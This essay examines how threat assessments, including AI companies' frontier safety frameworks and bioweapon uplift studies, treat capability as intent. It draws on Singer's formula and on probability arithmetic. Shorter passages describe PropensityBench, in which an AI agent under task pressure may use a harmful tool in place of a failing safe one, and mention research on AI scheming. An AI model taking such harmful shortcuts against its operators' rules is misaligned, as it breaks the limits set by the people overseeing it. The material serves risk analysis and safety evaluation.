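# Treating Capability as Intent in AI Threat Models, and the Evidence on Capabilities That Went Unused

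## What capability, intent and threat mean, and four reasons a capability goes unused

Threat assessment means judging who might cause a harm and how likely they are to cause it. Defence analysts usually split this judgment into capability, which is what a person, group or state is able to do, and intent, which is what it wants to do. Writers on the dangers of AI often establish capability but assume intent, and so conclude that a harm will happen after showing only that it could.

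In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argues that AI may soon let people of average ability carry out biological attacks that now take a highly skilled specialist. He worries that many people may want to kill on the scale of such attacks, and that if they get an easy way to do it, "sooner or later one of them will do it".

The essay's evidence about AI concerns ability. Justifying the word "will" also requires a view on how many people want to kill at that scale, how many of them would try, and how often they would succeed. Amodei is more careful here than most. He says the best objection to his position is the gap between what a model makes possible and what bad actors are inclined to do with it. He would bet against attacks happening as soon as they become widely possible, but he answers the objection by saying that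 even a very rare motive needs to appear only once. Shorter statements tend to omit the step from ability to action. Fortune (2026), for example, quoted Bill Gates as ranking the risk that a non-government group "will use open source AI tools" to devise a bioterrorism weapon above that of a natural pandemic, in a sentence that gives no probability.

### The terms

Capability is what an actor or an AI model can do if it tries, and it comes in degrees. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) separates three questions about an AI system and a harmful use: whether the system can do the thing at all, even once; how well, cheaply and reliably it does it; and whether people use it that way. Testers can learn much about the system before its release. How people will use it is harder to learn, because that depends on their skills, resources and intentions, which they keep hidden.

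Uplift is the extra ability an actor gains from AI over what other available tools already give. Goldstein and Sastry illustrate the need for the term with a 2023 exercise in which MIT students got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens. The exercise drew attention from policymakers and the press, but it included no comparison with an ordinary search engine, so it could not show that the chatbot had added anything. Later studies that made such comparisons had less clear-cut results.

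Intent is an actor's wish or plan to cause a particular harm. A group that wants to bomb a building does not necessarily want to cause an epidemic. Opportunity is the circumstances that let an able and willing actor go ahead, including access to materials and a target, enough time, and no one to stop them. For an AI system, opportunity depends largely on the tools and permissions its operators grant.

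Intent is an awkward word for an AI model because it is unclear whether models have wishes. Researchers instead measure propensity, which is how often a model uses a capability in given circumstances without being told to. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes what a model can do from what it would do. It borrows this distinction from assessments of dangerous people, which consider intent as well as ability.

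Propensity also differs from capability in how it relates to success. In standard test theory, more ability never lowers the chance of success on a task. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) treats a tendency as something that can be too strong or too weak, so it models the chance of success as high within a band and lower on both sides. One of its examples is a choice between a certain $10, an even chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so a very cautious chooser and a reckless one both miss the best option, and neither mistake comes from an inability to calculate. The team pushed six families of models towards one extreme or the other on four traits and found that capability and propensity together predicted behaviour better than either did alone. The traits were harmless, such as a preference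 for red over blue, so the result supports the method of measurement but doesn't show how often models choose harm.

A model with no harmful propensity can still be dangerous if someone uses it to do harm. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on AI "scheming", grants that the capability alone creates a risk, but one of a different order, because people can direct a fully compliant model. The relevant intent is then that of the person giving the instructions rather than the model's.

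A threat model is an account of who might cause a harm, by what steps, and how likely each step is. Sehwag and colleagues wrote one for their own tests that is unusually explicit about the actor, which is the AI agent itself. The agent has no malice. Its goal is to finish an assigned task, and the danger is that it takes a harmful shortcut when the task becomes difficult. Its capabilities are a set of simulated dangerous tools, and the things to protect are the rules and systems around it. In a threat model for human misuse, the actor is a person, and the author should explain what that person wants.

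### Singer's formula

The usual shorthand in defence circles is that threat equals capability times intent. Helen Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces it to a 1958 paper by the political scientist J. David Singer, who wrote it in this form:

perceived threat = estimated capability × estimated intent

Singer was writing about Cold War disarmament, and his argument depended on multiplying the two factors. If they were added, a well-armed friend would count as a serious threat because of its arms alone. When they are multiplied, the threat is zero if either factor is zero, however large the other is. An anaesthetist has the means to kill a patient every working day, yet the patient sensibly feels no threat. A man who hates the whole world but can do nothing about it poses no threat of mass killing either.

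A threat can therefore be removed by acting on either capability or intent. Singer's paper concluded that states should hand their weapons to the United Nations, which would act on capability. Greenhough observes that the Cold War threat eventually went away because the Soviet Union fell, which removed the intent but left the weapons in place. The danger shrank rather than went away, but the estimate of threat did fall much further than the number of warheads.

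Both factors in Singer's equation are estimates, and the result is a perceived threat. Planners can count missile silos from satellite images, but they have to infer intent, which is one reason they sometimes assume the worst about it. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, took a different approach in *Combating Terrorism* (1999), a review of chemical and biological terrorism. It listed both capability and intent among the factors a threat analysis should weigh, noted that some of the many possible threats are more likely than others, and warned against choosing countermeasures solely from worst-case scenarios.

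### From a product to a chain

Singer's formula has no units. Nobody can say what 0.3 of an intent is, and a small factor on one side may or may not offset a large one on the other. Counting people and attempts gets round the difficulty:

expected harm per year = number able × share who want to × share of those who try in a year × share of attempts that succeed × harm per success

Here is an example with invented numbers.

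- 1,000,000 people are able to carry out a certain kind of attack.
- 1 in 100,000 of them wants to, which leaves 10 people.
- 1 in 10 of those tries in any given year, which makes one attempt a year.
- 1 in 5 attempts succeeds, which makes 0.2 successful attacks a year, or one every five years on average.

If attacks occur independently at a steady rate of 0.2 a year, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18%. Over ten years, the expected number is 2, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−2), or about 86%.

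Almost none of the million people who could carry out the attack will do it, since 999,990 of them do not even want to, but someone probably will within a decade. "They could, so they will" is therefore badly wrong about any one of them and roughly right about the million taken together, though only because of the numbers in this example. "Sooner or later" is a much weaker claim than "within a decade", because it is true of any steady rate above zero, including one attack in five thousand years.

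Published models of AI risk use similar formulas. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the number of actors who conduct a type of attack, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage. The number of actors already reflects intent, because it includes only those who conduct attacks. The paper also cites a formula from Wisakanto and colleagues, in which the probability of a harmful scenario is the probability that a capability exists, times the probability of misuse if it exists, times the probability of harm if misuse occurs. Treating capability as intent means setting the probability of misuse in this formula to one.

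Each share in the chain applies only to the people left after the previous step. The share who want to do harm should therefore be measured among *able* people, where it may differ a good deal from the share in the general population. Amodei suggests that ability and motive have so far tended not to occur in the same person, because someone with the skill to cause an epidemic probably has a doctorate, a career, a stable temperament and a lot to lose. He fears that AI will give the same ability to people who have not been selected for these traits. If so, the low share observed among specialists would no longer be a guide to the share in the larger group.

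*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), whose estimates also multiply attempts, success rate and harm, raises the possibility that the volume of attacks may come to depend on AI capability instead of the number of attackers. One willing person with many AI agents could make hundreds of attempts a year. The third link is then better stated as the number of attempts per willing person, which can exceed one.

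Researchers can rarely observe the links separately, but they can sometimes count the use rate, the share of those with a capability who put it to harmful use in a stated period. In the invented example, the use rate is one able person in five million each year. An analyst who applies the rate from comparable past cases to a new case before looking at its details is using it as a base rate, and the past cases are the reference class. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on the risk of such attacks. The bound applies to the product of the links as a whole, because a hundred times as many willing people with a hundredth of the success rate would leave the same record.

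### Why a capability may look unused

Suppose a count of past cases finds many actors who could attack but hardly any attacks. The count may be wrong, since people who misuse a technology try to keep it secret, and Goldstein and Sastry warn that this skews any record of observed use. If the count is right, four explanations remain.

| Why nothing happened | Link in the chain | What follows about intent |
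|---|---|---|
| The actor did not want to use the capability | Share who want to | Intent was low |
| The actor did not really have it | Number able, or share who succeed | Nothing; the actor may have wanted to and failed |
| Someone or something stopped the actor | Share who try, or share who succeed | Nothing reassuring; a foiled attempt shows that intent was there |
| The actor did not recognise it | Number able, in practice | Nothing; the choice never came up |

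An unused capability is reassuring only if people lack the desire to use it, and then only about that kind of harm. Amodei lists reasons why biological weapons may deter violent people: the weapon may well infect its user, it doesn't suit the military-style fantasies that many of them have, and it is hard to aim at chosen victims. Someone deterred by these drawbacks may still want to kill by other means.

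The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, appeared more capable than it was. It had money, well-equipped laboratories and educated scientists, but GAO reports that some experts believe the attack did not kill more people because the agent was of poor quality and the method of spreading it was crude. The limited death toll was not evidence of restraint. People can also overestimate an AI model's capability from its test scores. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that a strong result on a reasoning task does not establish reliable planning, tool use or execution. If a model that scores well on such a test is never involved in a real attack, the reason may be that it could not have carried one out.

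A capability can also go unused because an obstacle blocks it. Since mid-2025 Anthropic has run a classifier, a second program that detects and blocks output related to biological weapons, on its more capable models. If no attack follows, the classifier may be the reason, in which case attacks would begin if the company removed it. A blocked request is weak evidence of intent, because students and curious people ask alarming questions too. Deterrence is a borderline case, because an actor who wants to attack but fears punishment has no plan to do so. It seems safer to class deterrence as an obstacle, since the actor would stop holding back if the fear went away.

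A capability can also go unused because nobody has discovered it. Goldstein and Sastry describe an elicitation problem, in which developers find out what a model can do largely by trial and error, and a small change may reveal a new capability. In one study, putting "Take a deep breath" before a request improved a model's performance. This kind of non-use can end as soon as somebody finds the right prompt. A capability can also seem unused because analysts are watching for the wrong use. In the 1980s, US government analysts feared that public source code for encryption would let the Soviets break into American networks. Instead, criminals used encryption to hide from the police. An analyst who counted only Soviet break-ins would have concluded that nobody was misusing the technology.

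Researchers can design experiments on AI models that rule out three of the four explanations. Sehwag and colleagues gave each model a safe tool and a harmful tool for the same task, and made the safe one return errors. They told the model that both tools reached the same goal, so it could hardly overlook the harmful one. The simulation supplied the dangerous ability, and the only obstacle was a written warning. A model that still avoided the harmful tool was showing something close to unwillingness. Nobody can run that experiment on terrorist groups or governments, so historians have to infer their reasons case by case from the surviving evidence.

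## Arguments for treating capability as if it were intent

Intentions are hard to read, so military planners have long planned around what an adversary could do. This does not always mean they have confused "could" with "will". Security engineers, officials who deal with catastrophic risks and philosophers who worry about widely available weapons also have reasons for setting intent aside, some much better than others.

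### Hidden intentions and countable weapons

Weapons are easier to observe than intentions, and they also change more slowly, since an army takes years to build. A country that disarms because its neighbour is friendly may find a hostile government in power there before it has time to rearm. The political scientist Robert Jervis, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), observed that leaders cannot bind their successors, or even themselves, to a peaceful course. Even perfect inspections cannot rule out that the other side will later turn aggressive and arm itself accordingly.

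In a research note on misperception, Jervis defined intention as how a state feels it will act in a wide range of future situations, and added that an actor may not know how it will act. A spy who read every paper in a foreign ministry might find no plan for a particular crisis because nobody had made one.

This is a stronger reason to assume the worst and plan by capability when waiting for clearer signs of intent is dangerous. Jervis compares Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain, protected by the sea, could let an aggressor show its intentions and still have time to stop it. Austria had strong powers on its borders and would have been in grave danger if it had waited that long, so it had to react to much weaker signs.

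The argument also assumes that capabilities are fairly easy to know, but they often aren't. Jervis, in *War and Misperception* (1988), notes that few people expected Germany's fast armoured attack to defeat France in 1940, and that governments before the war greatly overestimated the power of strategic bombing. He cites the historian Ernest May's view that before 1914 governments judged their rivals' intentions better than their capabilities, but doubts that they judged either well. The American estimate of Iraq's weapons in 2002 was another error about capability. Capability can also change quickly, since a new AI model can give millions of people a skill on the day of its release.

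Keren Yarhi-Milo's article *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) examines how governments judge intentions, using research from her book *Knowing the Adversary*. She reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports on British views of Nazi Germany and American views of the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and Ronald Reagan's second term. In each of the three cases, she traced which evidence people cited and whether their views changed when that evidence did.

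Intelligence agencies inferred intentions mainly from arsenals. Political leaders relied more on the adversary's behaviour and on their own impressions from meetings. In February 1978 Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, sent him a table that sorted Soviet conduct into benign, neutral and malignant, with no mention of Soviet weapons. Carter did not conclude that the Soviets were expansionist until they invaded Afghanistan. He took the invasion partly as a personal betrayal by Leonid Brezhnev, whom he had met six months earlier. Reagan came to trust Mikhail Gorbachev while American estimates still showed Soviet military power growing.

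Yarhi-Milo explains the agencies' preference partly by their strengths. Analysts can count weapons and track them over time, and George Tenet, a former director of central intelligence, said that intelligence is "much better at counting heads than divining what is going on inside them". Inferring intent from capability led to both overestimates and underestimates of threat. In the 1980s American agencies overestimated Soviet forces, which contributed to their overstating Soviet hostility. In the 1930s the British Chiefs of Staff reasoned that Germany would not risk war with Britain until its forces were ready, which in April 1938 they judged would not be before January 1942. War began in September 1939. An analyst who expects a state to do whatever it is capable of may also wrongly expect a reckless government to wait until its forces are ready.

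She also found circular reasoning in the American estimates. Analysts used assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate Soviet capabilities, then treated those capabilities as evidence of future intentions.

Yarhi-Milo did not test whose judgments were correct, so her study does not show that the leaders' method was better. Neville Chamberlain, for example, relied on personal impressions of Hitler and misjudged him. But the study is evidence against the claim that governments have to rely on capability. JISS, an Israeli security think tank, recommends basing assessments on observable commitments and stating in advance what would change the judgment. An analyst who infers intent directly from capability would find this hard, because only disarmament would count as evidence of peaceful aims.

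### Designing for an attacker who tries everything

Security engineers deliberately assume a very capable and determined enemy. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Designers of network protocols often assume an attacker who can read, block and alter every message, though they don't believe anyone is altering every message on the internet.

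Treating capability as intent makes sense because designers rarely know who will use a system or who will attack it. The same software may protect a collection of recipes and a hospital's records. An attacker looking for a way in will choose the weakest point, so strength elsewhere does not help much. Repairs also tend to cost more after release than at the design stage. The engineer wants to show that the system will hold if someone attacks it in a particular way. That is useful to know even if no one ever attacks, just as a bridge should be able to bear a full load of lorries even if it never has to.

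An analyst forecasting attacks has to know how many people will try. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Microsoft researchers Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley asked why most internet users come to no harm in a given year, although many have poor security. Their answer was largely economic. Criminals who attack millions of people at once need the whole campaign to be profitable, and many methods that would work against a particular victim are not profitable on average. The weaknesses are real, but anyone who assumed that attackers would use all of them would predict far too many victims.

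Worst-case design also helps little when resources are short. A team with a thousand flaws to repair and time for only a hundred needs to know which ones attackers are likely to use. AI companies apply a similar rule when they choose safeguards according to what a model could help someone do. This can be sensible, but a safeguard's existence is not evidence of how many people would have caused harm without it.

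A low rate of attack is not a good reason to remove defences, because some people form an intention to attack only when they see an easy opportunity. Someone who would never cut a lock, for example, may still take an unlocked bicycle.

### A small chance of a vast loss

A large enough harm can justify action even if it is unlikely. The best-known version of this argument comes from Ron Suskind's book *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), about American counter-terrorism after the attacks of September 2001. Suskind reports that Vice-President Dick Cheney said that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as if it were certain. According to Suskind, Cheney stressed that he was talking about the government's response, not its analysis.

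Severe damage can justify spending to prevent an unlikely attack, but it doesn't justify treating the attack as certain. Suppose an attack would do $1 trillion of damage and a programme would certainly prevent it. If the chance of the attack is 1%, the expected loss is $10 billion, so the programme is worth up to that amount. A cautious government might reasonably pay more, as people do when they buy insurance against ruin. But if it treats the attack as certain, it will pay up to $1 trillion, a hundred times the expected loss. If it faced a hundred such threats, each with a 1% chance, it would pay as if all of them would occur, when it should expect about one.

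The doctrine also fails when the response is itself dangerous. If a pre-emptive strike has a 1% chance of starting a catastrophic war, the same rule requires the government to treat that war as certain, so it would have to both strike and not strike.

In *Worst Cases* (2006), the sociologist Lee Clarke argues for "possibilistic" thinking, which means asking what would happen if a disaster occurred as well as how probable it is. Officials who hear that a disaster is very unlikely may never plan an evacuation or find out who would be in charge. For a rare or novel event, they may also have no record from which to calculate a probability. Stirling (2016), in a defence of the precautionary principle, similarly objects to risk assessments that give a single probability to possibilities that experts only assume they have fully described. This is a good reason to report a wide range instead of one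 figure, but not to choose the top of the range.

Furedi (2009), in *Precautionary Culture and the Rise of Possibilistic Risk Assessment*, attributes the shift from judging risks by their probability to judging them by their possibility to a growing belief that future risks are unknowable as well as unknown. Discussing terrorism and the millennium bug, the fear that computers would fail at the start of 2000, he argues that precaution mainly made people feel less secure. His criticism is strong against anyone who considers only whether an event is possible, because evidence may make an event much less likely without ruling it out. The millennium bug is a less convincing example, since programmers repaired a great deal of software before the date, and the lack of disaster could mean that the danger was small or that the repairs worked.

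*Probability Neglect*, by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002), describes the psychology behind such reactions. When a risk arouses strong emotion, people think about how bad the outcome would be and largely ignore how likely it is. In one experiment, people offered to pay about the same amount to remove a vividly described cancer risk from arsenic in water even when the risk differed tenfold. In another, people wanted about the same payment to accept a painful but harmless electric shock whether its chance was 1% or 100%. These people neglected probability without noticing, while a government that follows the one percent doctrine does so deliberately.

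Terrorists also try to produce fear. Sunstein argues in *Terrorism and Probability Neglect* (2003) that they understand probability neglect well enough to exploit it, and that the resulting fear can greatly exceed the harm once its low probability is taken into account. He does not conclude that people should ignore worst cases. In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, he observes that people also sometimes neglect them, and that reminders of real disasters can persuade people to take precautions.

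### One willing person among many

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom imagines that nuclear physics had turned out differently, so that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He argues that cities would be destroyed even though most people would never make one, because in any large population a few people would act out of hatred, revenge, greed, delusion or curiosity. He uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for actors who would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too, and finds it plausible that more than one person in a million is like this and could not be deterred.

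The arithmetic is short. Suppose that *N* people are able to carry out an attack, that each has a probability *p* of doing so successfully in a given period, and that they act independently. The chance that a particular person does not attack is 1 − *p*. The chance that none of them does is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so:

chance of at least one attack = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

| Chance that each able person attacks (*p*) | 1,000 able people | 1 million able people | 100 million able people |
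|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | over 99.9% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.1% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.01% | 9.5% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.001% | 1% | 63% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 9.5% |

The chance of at least one attack depends almost entirely on *p* × *N*, the expected number of attacks. When that number is far below one, an attack is unlikely, and when it reaches ten, an attack is nearly certain. If a million people are able to attack, the chance of an attack is 63% when *p* is one in a million and 1% when *p* is one in a hundred million. Most people have no feeling for the difference between those two values of *p*, since both sound like "hardly anyone".

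Bostrom's figure of one in a million is a plausible guess, and it covers only motive, while *p* also includes trying and succeeding. If one able person in a million is willing, a tenth of the willing try, and a tenth of those who try succeed, *p* falls to one in a hundred million. Bostrom's imaginary bomb is so easy to make that this reduction nearly disappears, but for a weapon that takes a team a year to build, it could be very large. A small *N* can lower the risk just as much. Bostrom says there would be little cause for alarm if only a handful of actors could launch a nuclear first strike and only one in a million such actors would choose to.

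The assumption of independence is the other weak point. Suppose the analyst's average estimate of *p* is one in a million, but there is a 90% chance that some drawback of the weapon stops everybody and a 10% chance that *p* is one in 100,000. With a million able people, the expected number of attacks is still one, but the chance of at least one attack is about 10% instead of 63%. For any given average *p*, uncertainty that affects everyone alike lowers the chance of at least one attack and makes several attacks more likely if any occur.

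Imitation has a similar effect. Bostrom suggests that people would be especially likely to attempt such an attack after someone else had carried one out. A quiet period could then end abruptly, and more attacks would follow the first than the simple formula implies. Group membership matters too, because one leader may decide for a hundred followers.

The expected number of attacks also affects what a government should do. When it is 0.1, halving *p* cuts the chance of at least one attack from 9.5% to 4.9%. When it is ten, halving *p* leaves the chance above 99%. Bostrom thinks that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk from widely available weapons of this kind by only 5% or 10%. He reasons that nobody knows how destructive a new technology would be, so the number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation could lie anywhere across several powers of ten, and halving the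 number of attackers covers only about a third of one. In a reply to Bostrom, Ćirković nevertheless proposes shrinking the residual through deradicalisation. That would help most where the expected number of attacks is already low.

### Why a detailed story seems likely

People usually encounter threats as stories, in which someone with a grievance finds a tool, gets the materials and carries out an attack. Each added detail makes the story easier to picture but less probable, because it is one more thing that has to be true.

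The conjunction fallacy, named by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, is the error of judging two things together as more likely than one of them alone. In a 1983 paper, they described Linda, a woman who had been active in social causes as a student, and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. About 85% of respondents chose the second option, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

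Professional forecasters made a similar error about war and diplomacy. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group for the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and that suspension. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. The invasion supplied a cause, which made the break in relations easier to imagine.

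A threat model with many plausible steps can mislead in the same way. If a plot has six steps, and each has a 70% chance of success given the earlier ones, the plot has about a 12% chance of succeeding. A reader who finds each step believable may think it more likely than not. Asking for counts instead of percentages can help reduce the error. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, about heart attacks and age, 65% of respondents made the error when asked for percentages, compared with 25% when asked how many out of 100 people fitted each description.

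### Preparing for an attack and expecting one

People buy fire insurance without expecting a fire, because the decision depends on the cost of the policy and the size of the loss as well as the chance of a fire. The same is true of public precautions. Suppose that a stockpile of medicine costs $20 million a year and would halve the damage from a $100 billion epidemic. It is worth buying if the chance of such an epidemic is above 0.04% a year. An official who put the chance at 0.1% would be right to buy it, despite being 99.9% sure that no such epidemic would come that year.

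People can mistake a precaution for evidence of the danger. A ministry may build a defence because an attack is possible, and a few years later its staff may cite the budget to show how serious the threat is. A threat assessment can guard against this by giving the estimated probability of an attack separately from the reasons for preparing. An article from NDU Press (2016), the US National Defense University's publisher, suggests a useful exercise in which analysts make the case that an opposing state has no aggressive intentions and see what evidence they would cite.

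Assuming the worst about everyone can have serious drawbacks. If a single willing person could destroy a city, and nobody can tell who that person is, the obvious response is to watch everyone. Bostrom describes a system in which everyone wears a collar with cameras and microphones, and computers check the recordings for suspicious acts. He calculates that it would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of the world's income. That figure leaves out the loss of privacy and the power the system would give a government. Bostrom acknowledges that the potential downsides are very serious, but he says almost nothing about them, partly because they are already well known. He leaves the overall weighing of the downsides against the benefits outside the scope of his paper.

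When states assume the worst of each other, they can help create the hostility they meant to guard against. This is the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. In Jervis's example, Britain needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping, but any such navy could also threaten other countries' coasts, trade and colonies. Those countries had reason to arm even if Britain meant them no harm, and Britain could then take their arms as proof of hostility. In 1949 the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, told the Senate that the NATO treaty was aimed only at armed aggression, and that any nation which felt threatened by it should remember the Biblical line about the guilty fleeing when nobody pursues them. By that reasoning, the United States could not have distinguished a frightened Soviet leader from one who was planning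 an attack.

Jervis considers the money spent on weapons less harmful than the cooperation that the two sides give up and the added danger of arms races and wars that neither wanted. He also warns against the opposite mistake. British leaders in the 1930s, partly because of what they believed about the causes of the First World War, treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances, and their policy helped bring about disaster.

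Some precautions avoid much of this problem. Jervis notes that a person who puts bars on the windows alarms only burglars. Medical stockpiles and software repairs are more like window bars than battleships, and a planner who cannot tell what a rival intends can adopt them without giving the rival a new reason to attack.

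## How AI misuse threat models get from what someone could do to what someone will do

The leading AI companies also base their plans mainly on capability. Their published frontier safety frameworks describe what each company will do when its most advanced models become able to contribute to severe harm. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, compares twelve of these frameworks and lists capability thresholds first among their shared elements. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on the same approach, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

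A capability threshold describes something a model might be able to do, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. A company adds safeguards when it finds that a model has reached the threshold, or when it cannot rule that out. It can do this without estimating how many people would want to use the model that way.

### How a threshold triggers safeguards

In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google starts with a kind of harm, identifies the main ways a model could cause it, and sets a "critical capability level" at the minimum capability a model would need to do so. Its testers then measure how close each new model comes to that level. They give the model extra tools and computing power because people who build on it later may do the same.

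If a model falls short of every level, Google treats its risk as acceptable, reasoning that the model lacks the abilities a severe attack would require. This follows from Singer's formula, in which a capability near zero keeps the threat near zero however many people want to attack. High capability alone doesn't make the threat high, and Google does not claim that it does. When a model reaches a level for misuse, the company adds safeguards and judges the remaining risk. Its staff may then consider how often people have tried to misuse models with similar abilities, and if the record suggests few attempts, the safeguards need not be as strong.

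Google's framework thus allows for a use rate, but only after capability has triggered the review, and it gives no figure for that rate. A model reaches the framework's threshold for CBRN weapons if it gives people with low to medium resources enough uplift to cause additional "expected harm at severe scale", and calculating expected harm requires an assumption about how many people will try.

In the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, a model crosses the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use one. Anthropic says the developer of such a model should make a strong case that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe by using it. That claim is only about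 relative probability. Doubling a chance of one in ten and doubling a chance of one in ten million both make an attack twice as likely, but a government would respond to them very differently.

For newly designed weapons, Anthropic considers a team with millions of dollars and recent graduates of leading doctoral programmes, and asks whether a model could replace the world-class specialist the team would otherwise have to recruit. It says in a footnote that it chose the sort of team that would be realistic for an actual attacker. In May, Anthropic (2026) revised the threshold to more closely match the feared threat. The policy therefore specifies the attacker's budget and education, but it doesn't estimate how many such teams exist or whether any of them wants to cause a pandemic.

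OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also tracks areas of capability, including biology and chemistry, and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework remains the foundation of its approach. The framework has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI had placed earlier models at High, but in a later announcement it concluded from test results and expert assessments that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". Failing to rule out an ability is a weaker finding than demonstrating it, and even a demonstration would not show who might use the ability or how often.

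The companies do judge intent when they decide who may bypass a safeguard. Anthropic's classifiers block dangerous biological information regardless of who asks for it or why. But according to its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic exempts some users whose legitimate work requires such information, after checking them by hand. One life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions, and a separate product without the classifiers was open only to people with US security clearances. Staff have to consider who someone is and what they want the model for before granting an exemption, but nobody had to consider this when setting the threshold.

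### From mass murder to biological weapons

The same Risk Report contains Anthropic's threat model for known chemical and biological weapons, which includes a clear step from ability to action. Anthropic starts from the fact that individuals and groups with modest resources sometimes attempt mass murder, for various reasons. It adds that they might kill far more people with such weapons, and that a sufficiently capable model could raise novices to the level of experts.

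Each of these statements is plausible, but an attack would also require some of the people who attempt mass murder to prefer this weapon to a gun or a bomb, and to keep working on it for months. Anthropic expects the process to take that long and to require dozens of questions to the model. It does not estimate what share of violent people would do either. It acknowledges that terrorists' chemical and biological attacks have so far been rare, with limited casualties. It also says it cannot tell how much a model would help in practice, partly because attackers' characteristics and skills are uncertain.

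Anthropic bases its case for acting on the size of the possible loss. It argues that the expected harm from a biological attack is substantial "even if the overall rate of attempts is relatively small", that defences are hard to build, and that there may be no early warning. This is a good reason to spend money on safeguards, but a "relatively small" rate could mean one attempt a year or one a century, and the expected harm would be a hundred times greater in the first case. Anthropic rated its models' overall contribution to catastrophic risk of this kind as "very low but not negligible".

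A company can revise such a rating without learning anything new about attackers. The Next Web, in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported that Anthropic had disclosed an eleven-month gap in its use of the classifiers, from May 2025 to April 2026. In *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the blog ai.rud.is noted that the company had retroactively worsened its assessment of this threat because of the gap. Anthropic had learned that a safeguard was partly missing, but it had no new evidence that more people wanted to get past it.

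### Tests in which the researchers supply the motive

Researchers have put much more work into measuring what AI models can help people do than into estimating what people will do. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by the American research organisation RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) questioned three models from 2024 about a laboratory task, which the paper treats as a test case for producing dangerous viruses. They found the models' guidance accurate. They argue against the reassuring view that such work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill people pick up by doing a job and find hard to put into words. They also cite as evidence a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical work to build a bomb.

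Brent and McKelvey conclude that models can already guide "motivated users" to develop biological weapons, and they warn that flawed safety assessments make the use of such weapons more likely. They assume intent by specifying "motivated" users. Their dialogues are good evidence that a model can give correct instructions, but they cannot show whether a novice could follow them or would have done worse with a search engine. The Norwegian case shows that a determined person can master difficult chemistry, but it was chosen because the bomber succeeded, and he used explosives rather than a biological weapon. To estimate a rate from his case, an analyst would need to know how many equally determined people failed or never tried.

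An uplift study compares people who are given an AI model with people who have only the usual tools. In an Anthropic trial, participants had two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring biological weapons. The control group could use the internet, and the others also had a version of Anthropic's model Claude with its safeguards removed. Graders from the consulting firm Deloitte marked the plans.

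| Group | Average mark | Compared with the internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | 1× |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% | 1.70× |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% | 2.53× |

A plan with a mark of 63% doesn't have a 63% chance of working, because one critical failure could ruin an otherwise excellent plan, and every participant who used Opus 4 ran into critical failures. The 2.53 figure is a ratio of marks, so an analyst can't simply multiply a historical attack rate by it. Anthropic had set 2.8 as the level that would call for stronger safeguards. Opus 4 fell short of that level, but Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway because, given all its evaluations, it was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for them.

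*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 article from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes other studies, some testing whether novices can write a good protocol and some testing whether they can carry out the work. In one study, non-experts using an advanced model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for a virology task, compared with people using only the internet. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this does not mean that they were 4.7 times as likely to succeed. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, the success rate with AI would have been about 54%. If only 2% had succeeded, it would have been about 9%.

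The laboratory trial, which involved 153 participants and mid-2025 models, had a less alarming result: it found no significant effect of AI on whether people completed a multi-stage task. The difference between the two results somewhat supports the view that tacit knowledge matters, because a person with a sound protocol can still get the lab work wrong. But the trial doesn't prove that AI gives no help. A trial of this size can miss a moderate effect, especially if few people in either group finish, and developers have released much stronger models since.

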